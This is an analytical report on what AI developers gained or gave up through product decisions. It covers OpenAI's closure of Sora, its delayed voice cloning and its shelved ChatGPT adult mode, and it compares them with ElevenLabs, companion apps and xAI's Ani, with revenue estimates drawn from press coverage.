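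Under these conditions, popularity can make things worse. Most internet companies can serve another user for almost nothing, so they can build an audience before charging it. But every new Sora user took chip time from something else. At $1.30 a clip, someone who used the full free allowance would have cost OpenAI about $195 a month, close to the price of its most expensive individual subscription. If Sora had kept growing, OpenAI would have had to charge much more, ration videos or slow its other products.

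Sora's share of OpenAI's compute was small, however. A million dollars a day is about 4 percent of what the company was spending to serve its users in late 2025. The cancelled training run and later versions of the model would have added to this. Brockman's explanation concerns this future development. He called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT and said that developing both was very hard with limited compute. OpenAI kept its image generator because it is popular and shares the GPT models' basic design, so most work on one also helps the other. Sora did not improve the language models, and the number of chips it received surprised some OpenAI researchers.

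OpenAI had reason to stress the shortage, since a company preparing to sell shares would rather describe a closure as discipline than as the failure of a heavily promoted app. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* attributes the closure entirely to the need for chips and dismisses the bills and the copyright trouble. That explanation is too narrow, because Sora needed fewer chips in March than in October as a result of losing users, and OpenAI would surely have hesitated longer to close a growing app with paying customers. But the app's decline alone doesn't easily explain why OpenAI also kept video out of ChatGPT. ChatGPT had the huge audience that Sora lacked, and OpenAI still judged that video wasn't worth the compute.

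Evans (2026), in *22 March 2026*, regards OpenAI's side projects as experiments in finding something more durable than a model that rivals can match, so closing them also gave up a chance of finding it. Altman thought this loss was worth accepting. He compared the decision to OpenAI's earlier choice to stop several promising projects, including robotics, to concentrate on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

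### Could video have paid?

Other companies did earn money from AI video. Kling, a generator owned by the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, brought in more than 300 million yuan (about $42 million) in the third quarter of 2025, about twenty times what people spent in the Sora app in total. Kling sells subscriptions and credits, largely to people who make videos for work and can compare the price of a clip with the cost of filming it. Sora's users mostly made jokes for their friends and had little reason to pay.

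Investors have also backed the idea. Runway, an American company that specialises in video, raised $308 million in April 2025, although that reflects its backers' expectations rather than revenue from customers. Google includes its video model, Veo, in its AI subscriptions, so Veo's revenue is as hard to isolate as Sora's share of ChatGPT's revenue.

Sora's losses may therefore reflect OpenAI's product more than the market. When Sora closed, its best version ranked only 19th on a public leaderboard of video models, well behind those of ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. OpenAI had also just begun testing a version for businesses, the customers most likely to pay. A better model with higher prices might have covered its costs.

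It would still have been a small business for OpenAI. At its rate in that quarter, Kling would take in about $170 million a year, less than 1 percent of OpenAI's run-rate revenue at the end of 2025. Kuaishou and Runway have fewer other uses competing with video for computing power. Google is a closer comparison, since it also sells chatbots and coding tools. But Google designs its own AI chips and owns YouTube, where a good video generator can bring in money without users paying for clips, so the product can be worth keeping there even if it is worth closing at OpenAI.

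### OpenAI after Sora

Codex was growing quickly before OpenAI closed Sora. Simo reported more than two million weekly users in March, about four times as many as in January, so the chips taken from Sora can't have caused that growth. In April Brockman said OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic in coding and that people who compared the two tended to prefer OpenAI's tool. He was not a neutral judge, but he conceded that it was still weaker at designing user interfaces.

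Eight months after the closure, OpenAI was competing for the lead in AI models but had not clearly regained it. In September it announced a model called Astra, which prompted Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, second among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

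The effect on coding and business revenue is harder to judge. Mowshowitz listed competition from OpenAI among the causes of Anthropic's slower third quarter, so OpenAI probably won some of the customers it wanted. Closing Sora probably contributed only a little to this. It freed a few percent of OpenAI's serving capacity, while the company was also adding data centres and moving staff and management attention to its coding and business products. Most of Spud's quality also came from earlier work, since Brockman described the model as the result of about two years of research.

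## What did holding back voice cloning cost?

OpenAI kept voice cloning from most customers for almost two years, and the delay probably cost it less than a week's revenue. It now sells cloned voices to selected businesses. Generating speech takes far less computing power than generating video, so waiting saved OpenAI little of it. OpenAI said it waited because of the risk of misuse. The delay was therefore closer to a sacrifice than the closure of Sora was.

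### How a model copies a voice

Speech software once needed hours of recordings to imitate one person. Newer models learn from thousands of speakers how voices differ in pitch, accent and rhythm, so they can imitate a new voice from only a few seconds of audio.

VALL-E 2, a model Microsoft researchers described in 2024, generates speech much as a chatbot generates text. A separate program turns sound into numbered codes, about 75 sets for each second. The model receives the codes for a short voice sample, along with a transcript of the sample and the new text. It then predicts which codes would follow if the same speaker went on to read the new text. The program turns the predicted codes back into sound.

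The first VALL-E sometimes got stuck repeating an audio code. VALL-E 2 checks for repetition, and it predicts codes in groups, which shortens the sequence. The Decoder's *VALL-E 2* reports that a three-second voice sample is enough, but ten seconds gives audibly better results. Microsoft found the speech as natural as human recordings, though it tested this on only two standard datasets.

A model like this can speak in a preset voice or a cloned one, and the main difference is who supplies the voice sample. The developer hires an actor to record a preset voice, while a customer who wants a clone uploads a recording, which might be of anyone. A developer can therefore refuse cloning and still sell speech from the same model.

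### Why developers were cautious

Criminals were already using cloned voices when OpenAI previewed its model in March 2024. GZERO Media mentions automated calls that imitated President Biden and calls that imitated a child asking a parent for money. The fake Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the January primary. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that American regulators made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February. Some banks accepted a customer's voice as a password.

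The security firm Pindrop traced the Biden call to software from ElevenLabs, the leading specialist in AI voices. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible and kept growing. A similar scandal might have hurt OpenAI more, because it had a much larger business to protect and was asking governments to trust it in an election year.

Preset voices carry some of the same risk. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress and had not meant to imitate Johansson.

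### What each company decided

OpenAI developed its cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the model powered ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023, using only real voices the company had selected. OpenAI was therefore earning some money from Voice Engine while it withheld cloning.

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) announced a preview of its voice-cloning model, which OpenAI had been testing with a few partners since late 2023. HeyGen used the model to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent, tell listeners that the voice was artificial,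 and prevent individual users from making their own clones. OpenAI left open whether it would ever release the model widely.

A year later the company was looking for ways to let developers bring their own voices, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces next generation audio models to power voice agents*. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a product called Custom Voices, 21 months after the preview and about three years after OpenAI built Voice Engine.

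OpenAI still restricts who can clone a voice. According to its developer guide, customers must apply through the sales team, and only "eligible customers" get access. An approved customer uploads a sample of up to 60 seconds and a second recording of the same person reading a fixed consent sentence. The system rejects the request if the speakers don't match. Each organisation can make up to 20 voices.

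Any developer who pays for OpenAI's programming interface can create a different kind of custom voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent, without using a recording. OpenAI's rules forbid asking for an imitation of a named person. These voices probably satisfy many customers who would otherwise have wanted a clone.

For approved businesses, then, OpenAI's refusal turned out to be a delay. For everyone else it remains a restriction.

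Microsoft's refusal applied to one model, VALL-E 2, which it calls "purely a research project" and has no plans to put into a product. Microsoft's researchers wanted a way to confirm a speaker's approval before anyone used the model on real people. But the company's cloud business has sold a separate cloning service, Personal Voice, to approved customers since 2024. Microsoft also advertises "custom voice uploads" in a post on newer audio models.

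In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could match a voice from a two-second sample. Meta published the research but withheld the model and its code because of possible misuse. Voicebox seems never to have become a product, which makes it the closest of these cases to a permanent refusal. But in July 2025, Meta bought PlayAI, a startup that sold voice cloning.

Google's cloud business introduced Instant Custom Voice in 2025 and, from the start, offered it only to customers it had approved. The product needs about ten seconds of audio to clone a voice.

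Cloning is easier to buy from xAI. Its customers can create a voice in its online console from a clip of up to 120 seconds, although creating voices automatically through software requires a business contract, according to the company's guide. In a copy of the guide that Tech Dev Notes (2026) published in June, the feature is limited to the United States and excludes Illinois. Illinois is probably excluded because its biometric data law lets people sue companies that collect their voiceprints without consent.

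### What ElevenLabs earned in the meantime

ElevenLabs' revenue is the best measure of what the larger developers passed up. The company released its first realistic speech model in early 2023, when OpenAI already had Voice Engine. Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*, reports that ElevenLabs took about 20 months to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts). It reached $200 million ten months later and $300 million five months after that, at the end of 2025.

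By November 2026 the figure was $700 million, according to *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors valued ElevenLabs at $9 million in 2022 and $22 billion in September 2026.

ElevenLabs has grown impressively, but it is small next to the frontier developers. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Anthropic's at $81 billion. ElevenLabs' revenue is 1.4 percent of OpenAI's and 0.9 percent of Anthropic's. The first figure has hardly changed since the end of 2025, when it was about 1.5 percent.

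The same figures give a rough ceiling on the cost of OpenAI's delay. ElevenLabs' annual recurring revenue rose from less than $100 million in March 2024 to about $300 million in December 2025, so it took in less than $300 million in total over those 21 months. That equals about five days of OpenAI's revenue at its end-of-2025 rate, and OpenAI would surely have won much less than all of it. The market might have grown faster with OpenAI in it, but cloning would have had to become several times as popular to change the result much.

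Much of ElevenLabs' revenue doesn't depend on cloning. ElevenLabs (2026) reports that larger organisations now provide 55 percent of its revenue and that its fastest-growing product is a platform for automated agents, which handle refunds, insurance renewals and medical appointments. A preset voice is good enough for many of these calls. Suppose that half of the company's revenue needs cloning and that OpenAI could take half of that by lifting its restrictions. It would then gain $175 million a year, or about 0.35 percent of its revenue. Landymore reports that OpenAI's revenue was 20 percent, or about $12.5 billion, below what the company had hoped for, so unrestricted cloning would make up very little of the shortfall.

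The loss looks larger when measured by valuation. At the $33 billion price under discussion in November, ElevenLabs would be worth about 47 times its recurring revenue, while Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 19 times its run-rate revenue. Investors evidently expect voice to keep growing quickly. Even so, all of ElevenLabs would be worth only about 2 percent as much as Anthropic, and a frontier developer with a cloning product would own only part of such a business.

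OpenAI saved little compute by holding back voice cloning. Its speech model of March 2025 cost developers about 1.5 cents a minute, by Neowin's figures, or a quarter of a cent for ten seconds. The analyst's estimate for ten seconds of Sora video was $1.30, about 500 times as much. OpenAI may have priced speech below what it cost to run, but the gap is too large for that to matter. Waiting mainly spared OpenAI legal and reputational risk, and nobody has published a figure for either.

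### Buying speech from a supplier

Anthropic instead bought its speech technology. Claude got a voice mode in May 2025, about a year after its rivals. The voice came from ElevenLabs, according to Anthropic's own list of suppliers, which Simon Willison quoted in *Using voice mode on Claude Mobile Apps*. The Decoder inferred in *Anthropic's Claude uses Elevenlabs technology for speech features* (2025) that Anthropic either had not trained its own audio models or had not made them good enough. In March 2025, Mike Krieger had told the Financial Times that Anthropic was discussing voice with both Amazon and ElevenLabs (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

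In such a system, one program turns the user's speech into text, Claude writes a reply, and the supplier's model reads it aloud in one of a few preset voices. Users can't upload a voice to copy, so Anthropic can offer a voice product without having to check that people agreed to have their voices cloned.

The chain also lets Anthropic improve one part at a time. *Claude's voice mode is getting a lot more useful* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic let voice users choose its stronger Opus and Sonnet models, not just the small, fast Haiku, and connect their conversations to tools such as Notion and Canva. None of this required a new speech model. ConductAtlas (2026) saved a copy of Anthropic's supplier list that month, and it still named ElevenLabs for Claude's business version.

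Buying has drawbacks. Turning speech into text discards the speaker's tone, and each step adds a short delay. OpenAI also sells models that take in and produce speech directly, which avoids both problems. Anthropic also has to pay its supplier, at a price that is private. At OpenAI's list price of 1.5 cents a minute, ten minutes of listening a day would cost $4.50 a month, a large share of a $20 subscription. Most people use voice far less than that, and Anthropic limits how much free users can talk.

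### Did the delay give specialists a lasting lead?

OpenAI's caution probably explains only part of ElevenLabs' lead. The delay helped ElevenLabs most with narrators, video makers and game studios, who often want a particular voice and had no comparable OpenAI product to buy. Customers who only needed text read aloud could already buy OpenAI's preset voices in March 2024. ElevenLabs grew anyway, which suggests it gained more from concentrating on speech than from offering voice cloning.

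ElevenLabs also kept growing after OpenAI widened access. It added about $400 million of recurring revenue in the eleven months after December 2025, more than in its entire history up to then. This is a weak test, since OpenAI still turns many customers away. xAI's sales are a better test, but they are too recent to have had much effect.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all offer voice cloning now, so it no longer sets ElevenLabs apart. ElevenLabs says its newest model leads independent rankings, but a rival could overtake it with a single release. Its customer relationships would take longer to match. The company covers more than 90 languages and sends its own engineers to adapt its agents to each customer. Those agents handle over 15 million conversations a week.

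Frontier developers that leave voice generation to specialists can still earn money from this market by selling them language models. ElevenLabs pays to use these models, and when one of its agents answers a call, a model from a company such as OpenAI may generate the reply.

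## Why did OpenAI promise erotica in ChatGPT and then shelve it?

OpenAI probably promised erotica to keep and attract users who wanted a less restricted chatbot. It shelved the plan five months later, after some investors judged the likely gain too small for the risk. The company also had no reliable way to keep minors out, and it was turning to business customers, who had no use for the feature.

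### What OpenAI's rules permitted

ChatGPT's rules on sexual content were strict at first. In May 2024, according to Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI banned most sexually explicit or suggestive material. That month the company published the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. It barred models from producing anything unsuitable for a conversation at work, such as erotica. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes a comment below the rule, in which OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly provide such content "in age-appropriate contexts".

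The comment did not change what ChatGPT would write. When some commentators took it as a plan for pornography, OpenAI said it had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography", Quartz reported. The company did want to explore conversations about sexuality in suitable settings.

OpenAI relaxed the rule in February 2025. Its *Model Spec* (2025) dropped the workplace test. It still barred models from generating erotica, but added an exception for "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" where it was appropriate. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the wider update as a commitment to intellectual freedom.

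OpenAI's exception for creative contexts was narrow. In its own example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. ChatGPT could refuse, or it could write a story with plenty of sexual tension and no explicit detail. An explicit version broke the rule, which neither users nor outside developers could switch off. ChatGPT could translate or edit explicit text that a user pasted in, provided it added nothing explicit. OpenAI also noted that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", and said it was exploring how to allow erotica while keeping a firm ban on sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

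OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT had barely changed by 27 October 2025, about two weeks after Sam Altman promised erotica. In the edition published that day (OpenAI, 2025), an explicit story set on a train still broke the rules. OpenAI no longer listed a flat refusal as an acceptable response to a request for one, so it now expected ChatGPT to write a milder version. The company still said it was "exploring" erotica.

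ChatGPT has never officially offered explicit erotica on request, so OpenAI has no sales figures for it. People had long coaxed the chatbot into sexual role play anyway, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*.

### A refusal that lasted two months

In August 2025 Altman cited sexual content as an example of a way to grow that OpenAI had turned down. The podcast host Cleo Abram had asked him to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning the AI race. He replied that OpenAI could do many things that would "juice growth" or revenue in the short term but work against its users' interests. When Abram pressed him for an example, he thought for five seconds and said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet."

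xAI had introduced such a character, a sexualised anime woman called Ani, for its Grok chatbot a month earlier. Abram suggested that an avatar like that would get people to spend more time in ChatGPT, and Altman answered that apparently it does. He evidently believed that OpenAI was paying a price for its restraint, though he gave no estimate of it.

Futurism's *A Company of Integrity* (2025) recounts that OpenAI told developers at its conference in early October that it would support apps for over-18s once it had age checks. On 14 October, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, though two months earlier he had been proud of refusing something similar. He explained that OpenAI had been careful because of unhealthy attachments to AI and could now safely relax most of its restrictions. When the post drew more criticism than he had expected, he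 responded that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the new policy to the age limits on R-rated films.

Altman could defend both positions, because a written sex scene is different from a character that plays a girlfriend. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, drew this distinction after his post, saying she worried more about AI romance than AI erotica because a romance could leave the user vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot. But the two are hard to separate in one product. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had also promised a version of ChatGPT that would act like a friend to anyone who wanted one, and a chatbot that does that and also writes erotica is close to a companion product.

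The announcement was hasty. Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) describes it as an offhand remark that surprised the company's press team. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds that Altman gave employees no warning and that OpenAI had introduced its new council of wellbeing advisers only hours earlier. The developer guidelines show that OpenAI had already planned some adult content, but Altman's post committed the company to a date while it still lacked working age checks.

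### Two delays and a halt

OpenAI missed the December date. An executive said at a briefing that month that adult mode would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, and in January the company began introducing its age prediction software. In early March it postponed adult mode again, this time without a new date. It wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as the model's intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026). The company said it still wanted to release adult mode but needed more time.

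On 26 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) says OpenAI confirmed this to the newspaper and wanted long-term research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment, because there was too little "empirical evidence" so far. People inside the company had also discussed scrapping the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

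### Telling adults from teenagers

OpenAI had to know which users were adults before it could sell them erotica. Teenagers can lie about their date of birth, and asking everyone for an identity document would drive many adults away. OpenAI therefore chose age prediction, which uses a person's behaviour in ChatGPT to estimate whether they are under 18. The company told Nolan (2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*) that ChatGPT would treat anyone whose age it was unsure of as a minor and give adults ways to prove their age.

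The press reported error rates of about 10 and 12 percent for the age-estimation software, but the figures may measure different things. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* explains that the Wall Street Journal's 12 percent was the share of minors whom the software misclassified as adults at one point. About 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the software would have misclassified roughly 12 million of them.

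The Financial Times reported an error rate above 10 percent, but published summaries of its article don't specify whose ages the software got wrong. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about 100 million of them minors, a 10 percent error rate would let in 10 million teenagers if it applied to minors, or wrongly restrict 70 million people if it applied to adults. Restricting adults would lose sales and annoy customers, but it wouldn't expose children to erotica.

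OpenAI could have kept out more teenagers by treating more users whose age was uncertain as minors, but this would have forced more adults to prove their age. Some of those adults would have given up, particularly if they disliked linking their identity to sexual chats. Making adult mode safe enough to sell would therefore have made it less profitable.

The figure of 12 million overstates how many teenagers would have used adult mode, because many would never have looked for it and a separate proof of age would have stopped others. But even 1 percent of 12 million would be 120,000 minors a week, and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers. The company responded that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

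### Training a model to write erotica

OpenAI also had technical trouble with the models. It had trained them to avoid sexual content, so its engineers had to undo part of that training while leaving the rest intact. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that this was harder than expected. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

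A model imitates its training examples, and a large collection of erotic writing probably contains some scenes that a company would never want to publish. Engineers can remove those scenes before training, but they have to find nearly all of them. They can also check what the model writes, but an erotic chat may start harmlessly and change over dozens of messages. OpenAI employees warned that users tended to move toward more extreme content. The company was still struggling to block scenes of child abuse or sex without consent. It planned to launch with erotic text but not images, voice or video.

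### Objections from advisers and staff

OpenAI's wellbeing council unanimously opposed adult mode when the company briefed it in January 2026. Members argued that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The council's opposition didn't stop the project by itself, since OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead, and it was still promising a release in early March.

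The lawsuits against OpenAI gave the council's warning more weight. At least eight alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web. One came from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025. The family alleges that the chatbot had discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. These cases concern the ordinary chatbot, but adult mode would have encouraged the kind of attachment that the council feared, and the plaintiffs in a new lawsuit could have pointed out that OpenAI's own advisers had warned against it. In the week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI told investors in a document that the existing suits were among the main risks to its business. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was also investigating how chatbots affect children, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for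 erotic chatbot* (2026).

Some employees doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and one senior employee left because the company planned to offer it. "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family," he told the Financial Times.

### "Relatively small upside"

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some of OpenAI's investors had asked why the company would risk its reputation for an adult mode with "relatively small upside". heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* summarises the newspaper's report as saying that the mode would have added little to OpenAI's business. A scandal over sexual images made with Grok had alarmed investors, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

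The investors' judgment is rare direct evidence of how much a developer gave up by declining a product. In the other cases, an outsider has to estimate that amount from what another company earned, as with ElevenLabs and voice cloning. OpenAI's investors were judging OpenAI's own plan before the company made its decision. They had their own money at stake and would have shared in any profit, so they had no obvious reason to play down a product they expected to pay well.

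But the evidence is thin. It comes from two anonymous people describing the views of "some" investors, and no published account includes a revenue forecast. "Relatively small" may mean small for a company of OpenAI's size, which could still be a great deal of money. Altman seems to have been more optimistic, since the Wall Street Journal reported that he had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. In October 2025, an expert on dating chatbots predicted "quick money" for OpenAI (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*).

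Investors might have objected even to a profitable adult mode, as a rough calculation shows. If it had attracted 2 million extra subscribers at $20 a month, it would have earned about $500 million a year, adding about 2.5 percent to OpenAI's run-rate revenue, which was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. If investors valued the new revenue like the rest, the company's $730 billion valuation would have risen by about $18 billion. A scandal that lowered the valuation by 2.5 percent would have cancelled that gain. Alphabet briefly lost a larger percentage of its value over Gemini's inaccurate pictures, and erotica reaching children would be far more serious. Investors would also probably have paid less for revenue that carried this much legal risk.

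OpenAI has grown so much since then that the same $500 million would now add only about 1 percent to its revenue.

The chip shortage that ended Sora explains less about why OpenAI shelved adult mode, because an erotic text reply takes about as much computation as any other reply of the same length. By shelving it, OpenAI mainly saved its researchers' and managers' time and avoided legal and reputational risk.

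### Consumers or business customers?

OpenAI may have made the promise to compete for consumers. Its rivals already offered sexual or romantic chatbots, and Jessica Ji, a research analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that the company had seen strong demand from its users. Ji thought OpenAI might be trying to keep these users and attract people from specialised services such as Replika, which sells AI companions. Some ChatGPT users were angry at the time because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, which many had treated as a friend or partner. Almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the model. That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but Ji suspected that Altman's very public promise was partly a message to the angry users.

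Altman's stated principle that OpenAI should treat adults like adults probably also influenced the decision. OpenAI had been considering adult content since at least May 2024, long before xAI launched Ani. But the principle explains the direction of OpenAI's policy better than its timing. In August, Altman had said he was proud that OpenAI had no sex bot, and the company had no working age checks when he changed course in October. His remark about "juicing" growth suggests he knew that erotica might help the company grow.

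By March 2026 OpenAI was more worried about business customers, and Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) treats shelving erotica as part of the company's turn toward them. The Financial Times reported that investors were more interested in OpenAI's planned superapp. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that OpenAI had to choose between productivity software and entertainment and didn't want the pressure from regulators.

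The order of events supports this explanation. The wellbeing council had objected in January, and the problems with age prediction and training data were not new, yet OpenAI was still promising adult mode in early March. Later that month the company began cutting its "side quests", and it put adult mode on hold two days after the Sora announcement. OpenAI therefore probably gave up when it did because it was turning to business customers, while the unsolved safety problems made adult mode an easy project to cut. A finished and reasonably safe version might have survived, as ChatGPT's image generator did.

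OpenAI therefore shelved the project mostly to stay focused, though caution about lawsuits and reputation also mattered a good deal. The clearest candidate for a sacrifice is OpenAI's earlier refusal to offer sexual content, which Altman described with pride in August even though he expected such content to bring growth. OpenAI abandoned that refusal within two months. By the time it stopped the project in March, its investors expected to lose little from the decision.

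### Adult mode in December 2026

Adult mode is still shelved in December 2026, and OpenAI has not set a launch date. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian article from September, found that ChatGPT could discuss sex education, health and relationships but might still refuse explicit requests, and noted that OpenAI had not cancelled the idea. The research OpenAI said it wanted has no public deadline, so the halt could turn out to be a long delay.

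OpenAI has done more since March to separate teenagers from adults. On 18 August it launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on explicit sexual content. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that this version must not suggest it has personal feelings for the user. A separate teen version would make it easier to relax the rules for adults, but it still depends on OpenAI identifying teenagers correctly.

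In October the child safety group Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Better age prediction alone would not answer this criticism, because the group tested the product that OpenAI designed for teenagers. If OpenAI revived adult mode now, it would have to persuade parents and regulators that it could keep erotica from minors while a leading child safety group considers even its teen version unsafe.

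## What have AI companions and sexual content earned the companies that sell them?

AI companions and sexual content have attracted tens of millions of users, most of whom pay nothing. Companion apps together probably take in a few hundred million dollars a year, less than 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue. xAI went further into this market than any other frontier developer. Its products attracted users and some subscribers, but they also led to investigations and lawsuits that could cost xAI more than the products have earned.

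### Many users, little money

Character.AI, the best-known companion service, lets people chat with invented characters, from film heroes to boyfriends. Sacra's *Meta's Distribution Advantage Over Character.AI* reports that the service had 20 million monthly users, who spent about 75 minutes a day on it, and $30 million in annualised revenue as of July 2025, or $1.50 per user per year. At the main subscription price of $9.99 a month, about 250,000 subscribers, little more than 1 percent of users, would account for all of that revenue.

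Long conversations also use a lot of computing power. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that the service handles more than a billion queries a day, so the company earns roughly one dollar for every 12,000 queries. In January 2026 Character.AI and its partners halved the cost of each token, which matters because the company earns so little per user.

Replika, which sells a single AI friend or partner, earns more per user than Character.AI. Sacra estimates Replika's revenue at $24 to $30 million a year from about 2 million monthly users, or $12 to $15 each. Replika relies on subscriptions, which raises its revenue per user but limits its audience. The two companies therefore earn about the same amount, although Character.AI has ten times as many users.

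By July 2025, AI companion apps together had been downloaded 220 million times and users had spent $221 million in them, about a dollar per download, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures reported in BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025). Revenue in 2025 was running 64 percent above the year before and was on track to reach about $120 million. The top tenth of the apps earned 89 percent of revenue.

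If spending grew by another 64 percent in 2026, it would reach nearly $200 million. That figure excludes websites, which sell much of the explicit material because Apple and Google restrict it in their app stores. Doubling the total to allow for them gives $400 million, or 0.8 percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue. Website sales could be much larger, but even a market of $1 billion would equal only 2 percent.

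More recently, in August 2026, AppGoblin's *Character AI* estimated that Character.AI's iPhone app had 2.6 million monthly users and earned a little over $200,000 a month, nearly two thirds of it from advertising. New installations were falling. These figures don't suggest a boom, but they are rough and leave out Android phones and the website, so they can't be compared directly with Sacra's totals.

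Many more people are curious about AI romance than pay for it. Axios cites a finding from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute that about one in five American adults has chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partnership. That would be around 50 million people. Some presumably tried it once, and others used a general chatbot they already had. Companies that sell AI romance have to compete with free chatbots that can play a partner reasonably well.

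### What Ani added to Grok's revenue

xAI launched its companion Ani on 14 July 2025. Ani is a language model playing a character, with a synthetic voice and an animated body. The app kept a score of how well the user was getting on with her, and a high score unlocked more revealing clothes.

xAI had released its Grok 4 model five days before Ani, so daily figures are the best way to separate the effects of the two launches. BusinessGhana's *Grok's AI companions drove downloads* reports that daily iPhone downloads rose from 52,000 before Grok 4 to 197,000 two days after it, and that revenue rose by 325 percent. On the day after Ani's launch, downloads rose by 40 percent to 171,000, but revenue rose by just 9 percent, or about $28,000, to $337,000. That daily increase would have added up to about $10 million over a year if it had lasted.

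One day is too short for a firm estimate. Companions were available only to subscribers paying $30 a month, and anyone who had just subscribed for Grok 4 got Ani at no extra charge. Other people may have subscribed later, or kept a subscription they would otherwise have cancelled.

The monthly figures cover more time but mix several products. *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (Ariel, 2025) reports that Grok's app revenue after store fees rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. By then xAI had also released Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that could produce nudity, and Elon Musk was heavily promoting all of this on his social network, X.

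Chatbots without a companion like Ani also grew that summer. Gemini's app revenue rose 55 percent between June and August, and Claude's rose 40 percent. If Grok had grown at Gemini's rate, its revenue would have reached about $4 million in August. The remaining $2.8 million a month, or $33 million a year, is a generous estimate of what Ani and Imagine added, because Grok 4 surely brought in some of it. ChatGPT's apps earned $33 million in about five days. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Mobile App Revenue Increases Sixfold Since 2024* (2025) puts their revenue for January to July at $1.35 billion, compared with $25.6 million for Grok.

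Ani may have done more to increase Grok's audience. The investment firm a16z found that Grok's mobile use climbed nearly 40 percent in July, first with the release of Grok 4 and then with that of the companions, and that Ani was particularly popular at launch.

### The scandal over sexualised images

xAI had chosen this direction months before Ani appeared. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, report that in spring 2025 the company asked employees who prepared its training data to agree to work with sexual and other disturbing content. They write that xAI embraced sexualised material to increase use of Grok and ignored internal warnings. Some employees disliked being assigned to Ani. The engineers also had the same problem as those working on OpenAI's adult mode: they had to allow sexual chats while blocking anything involving children, and they found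 no quick fix.

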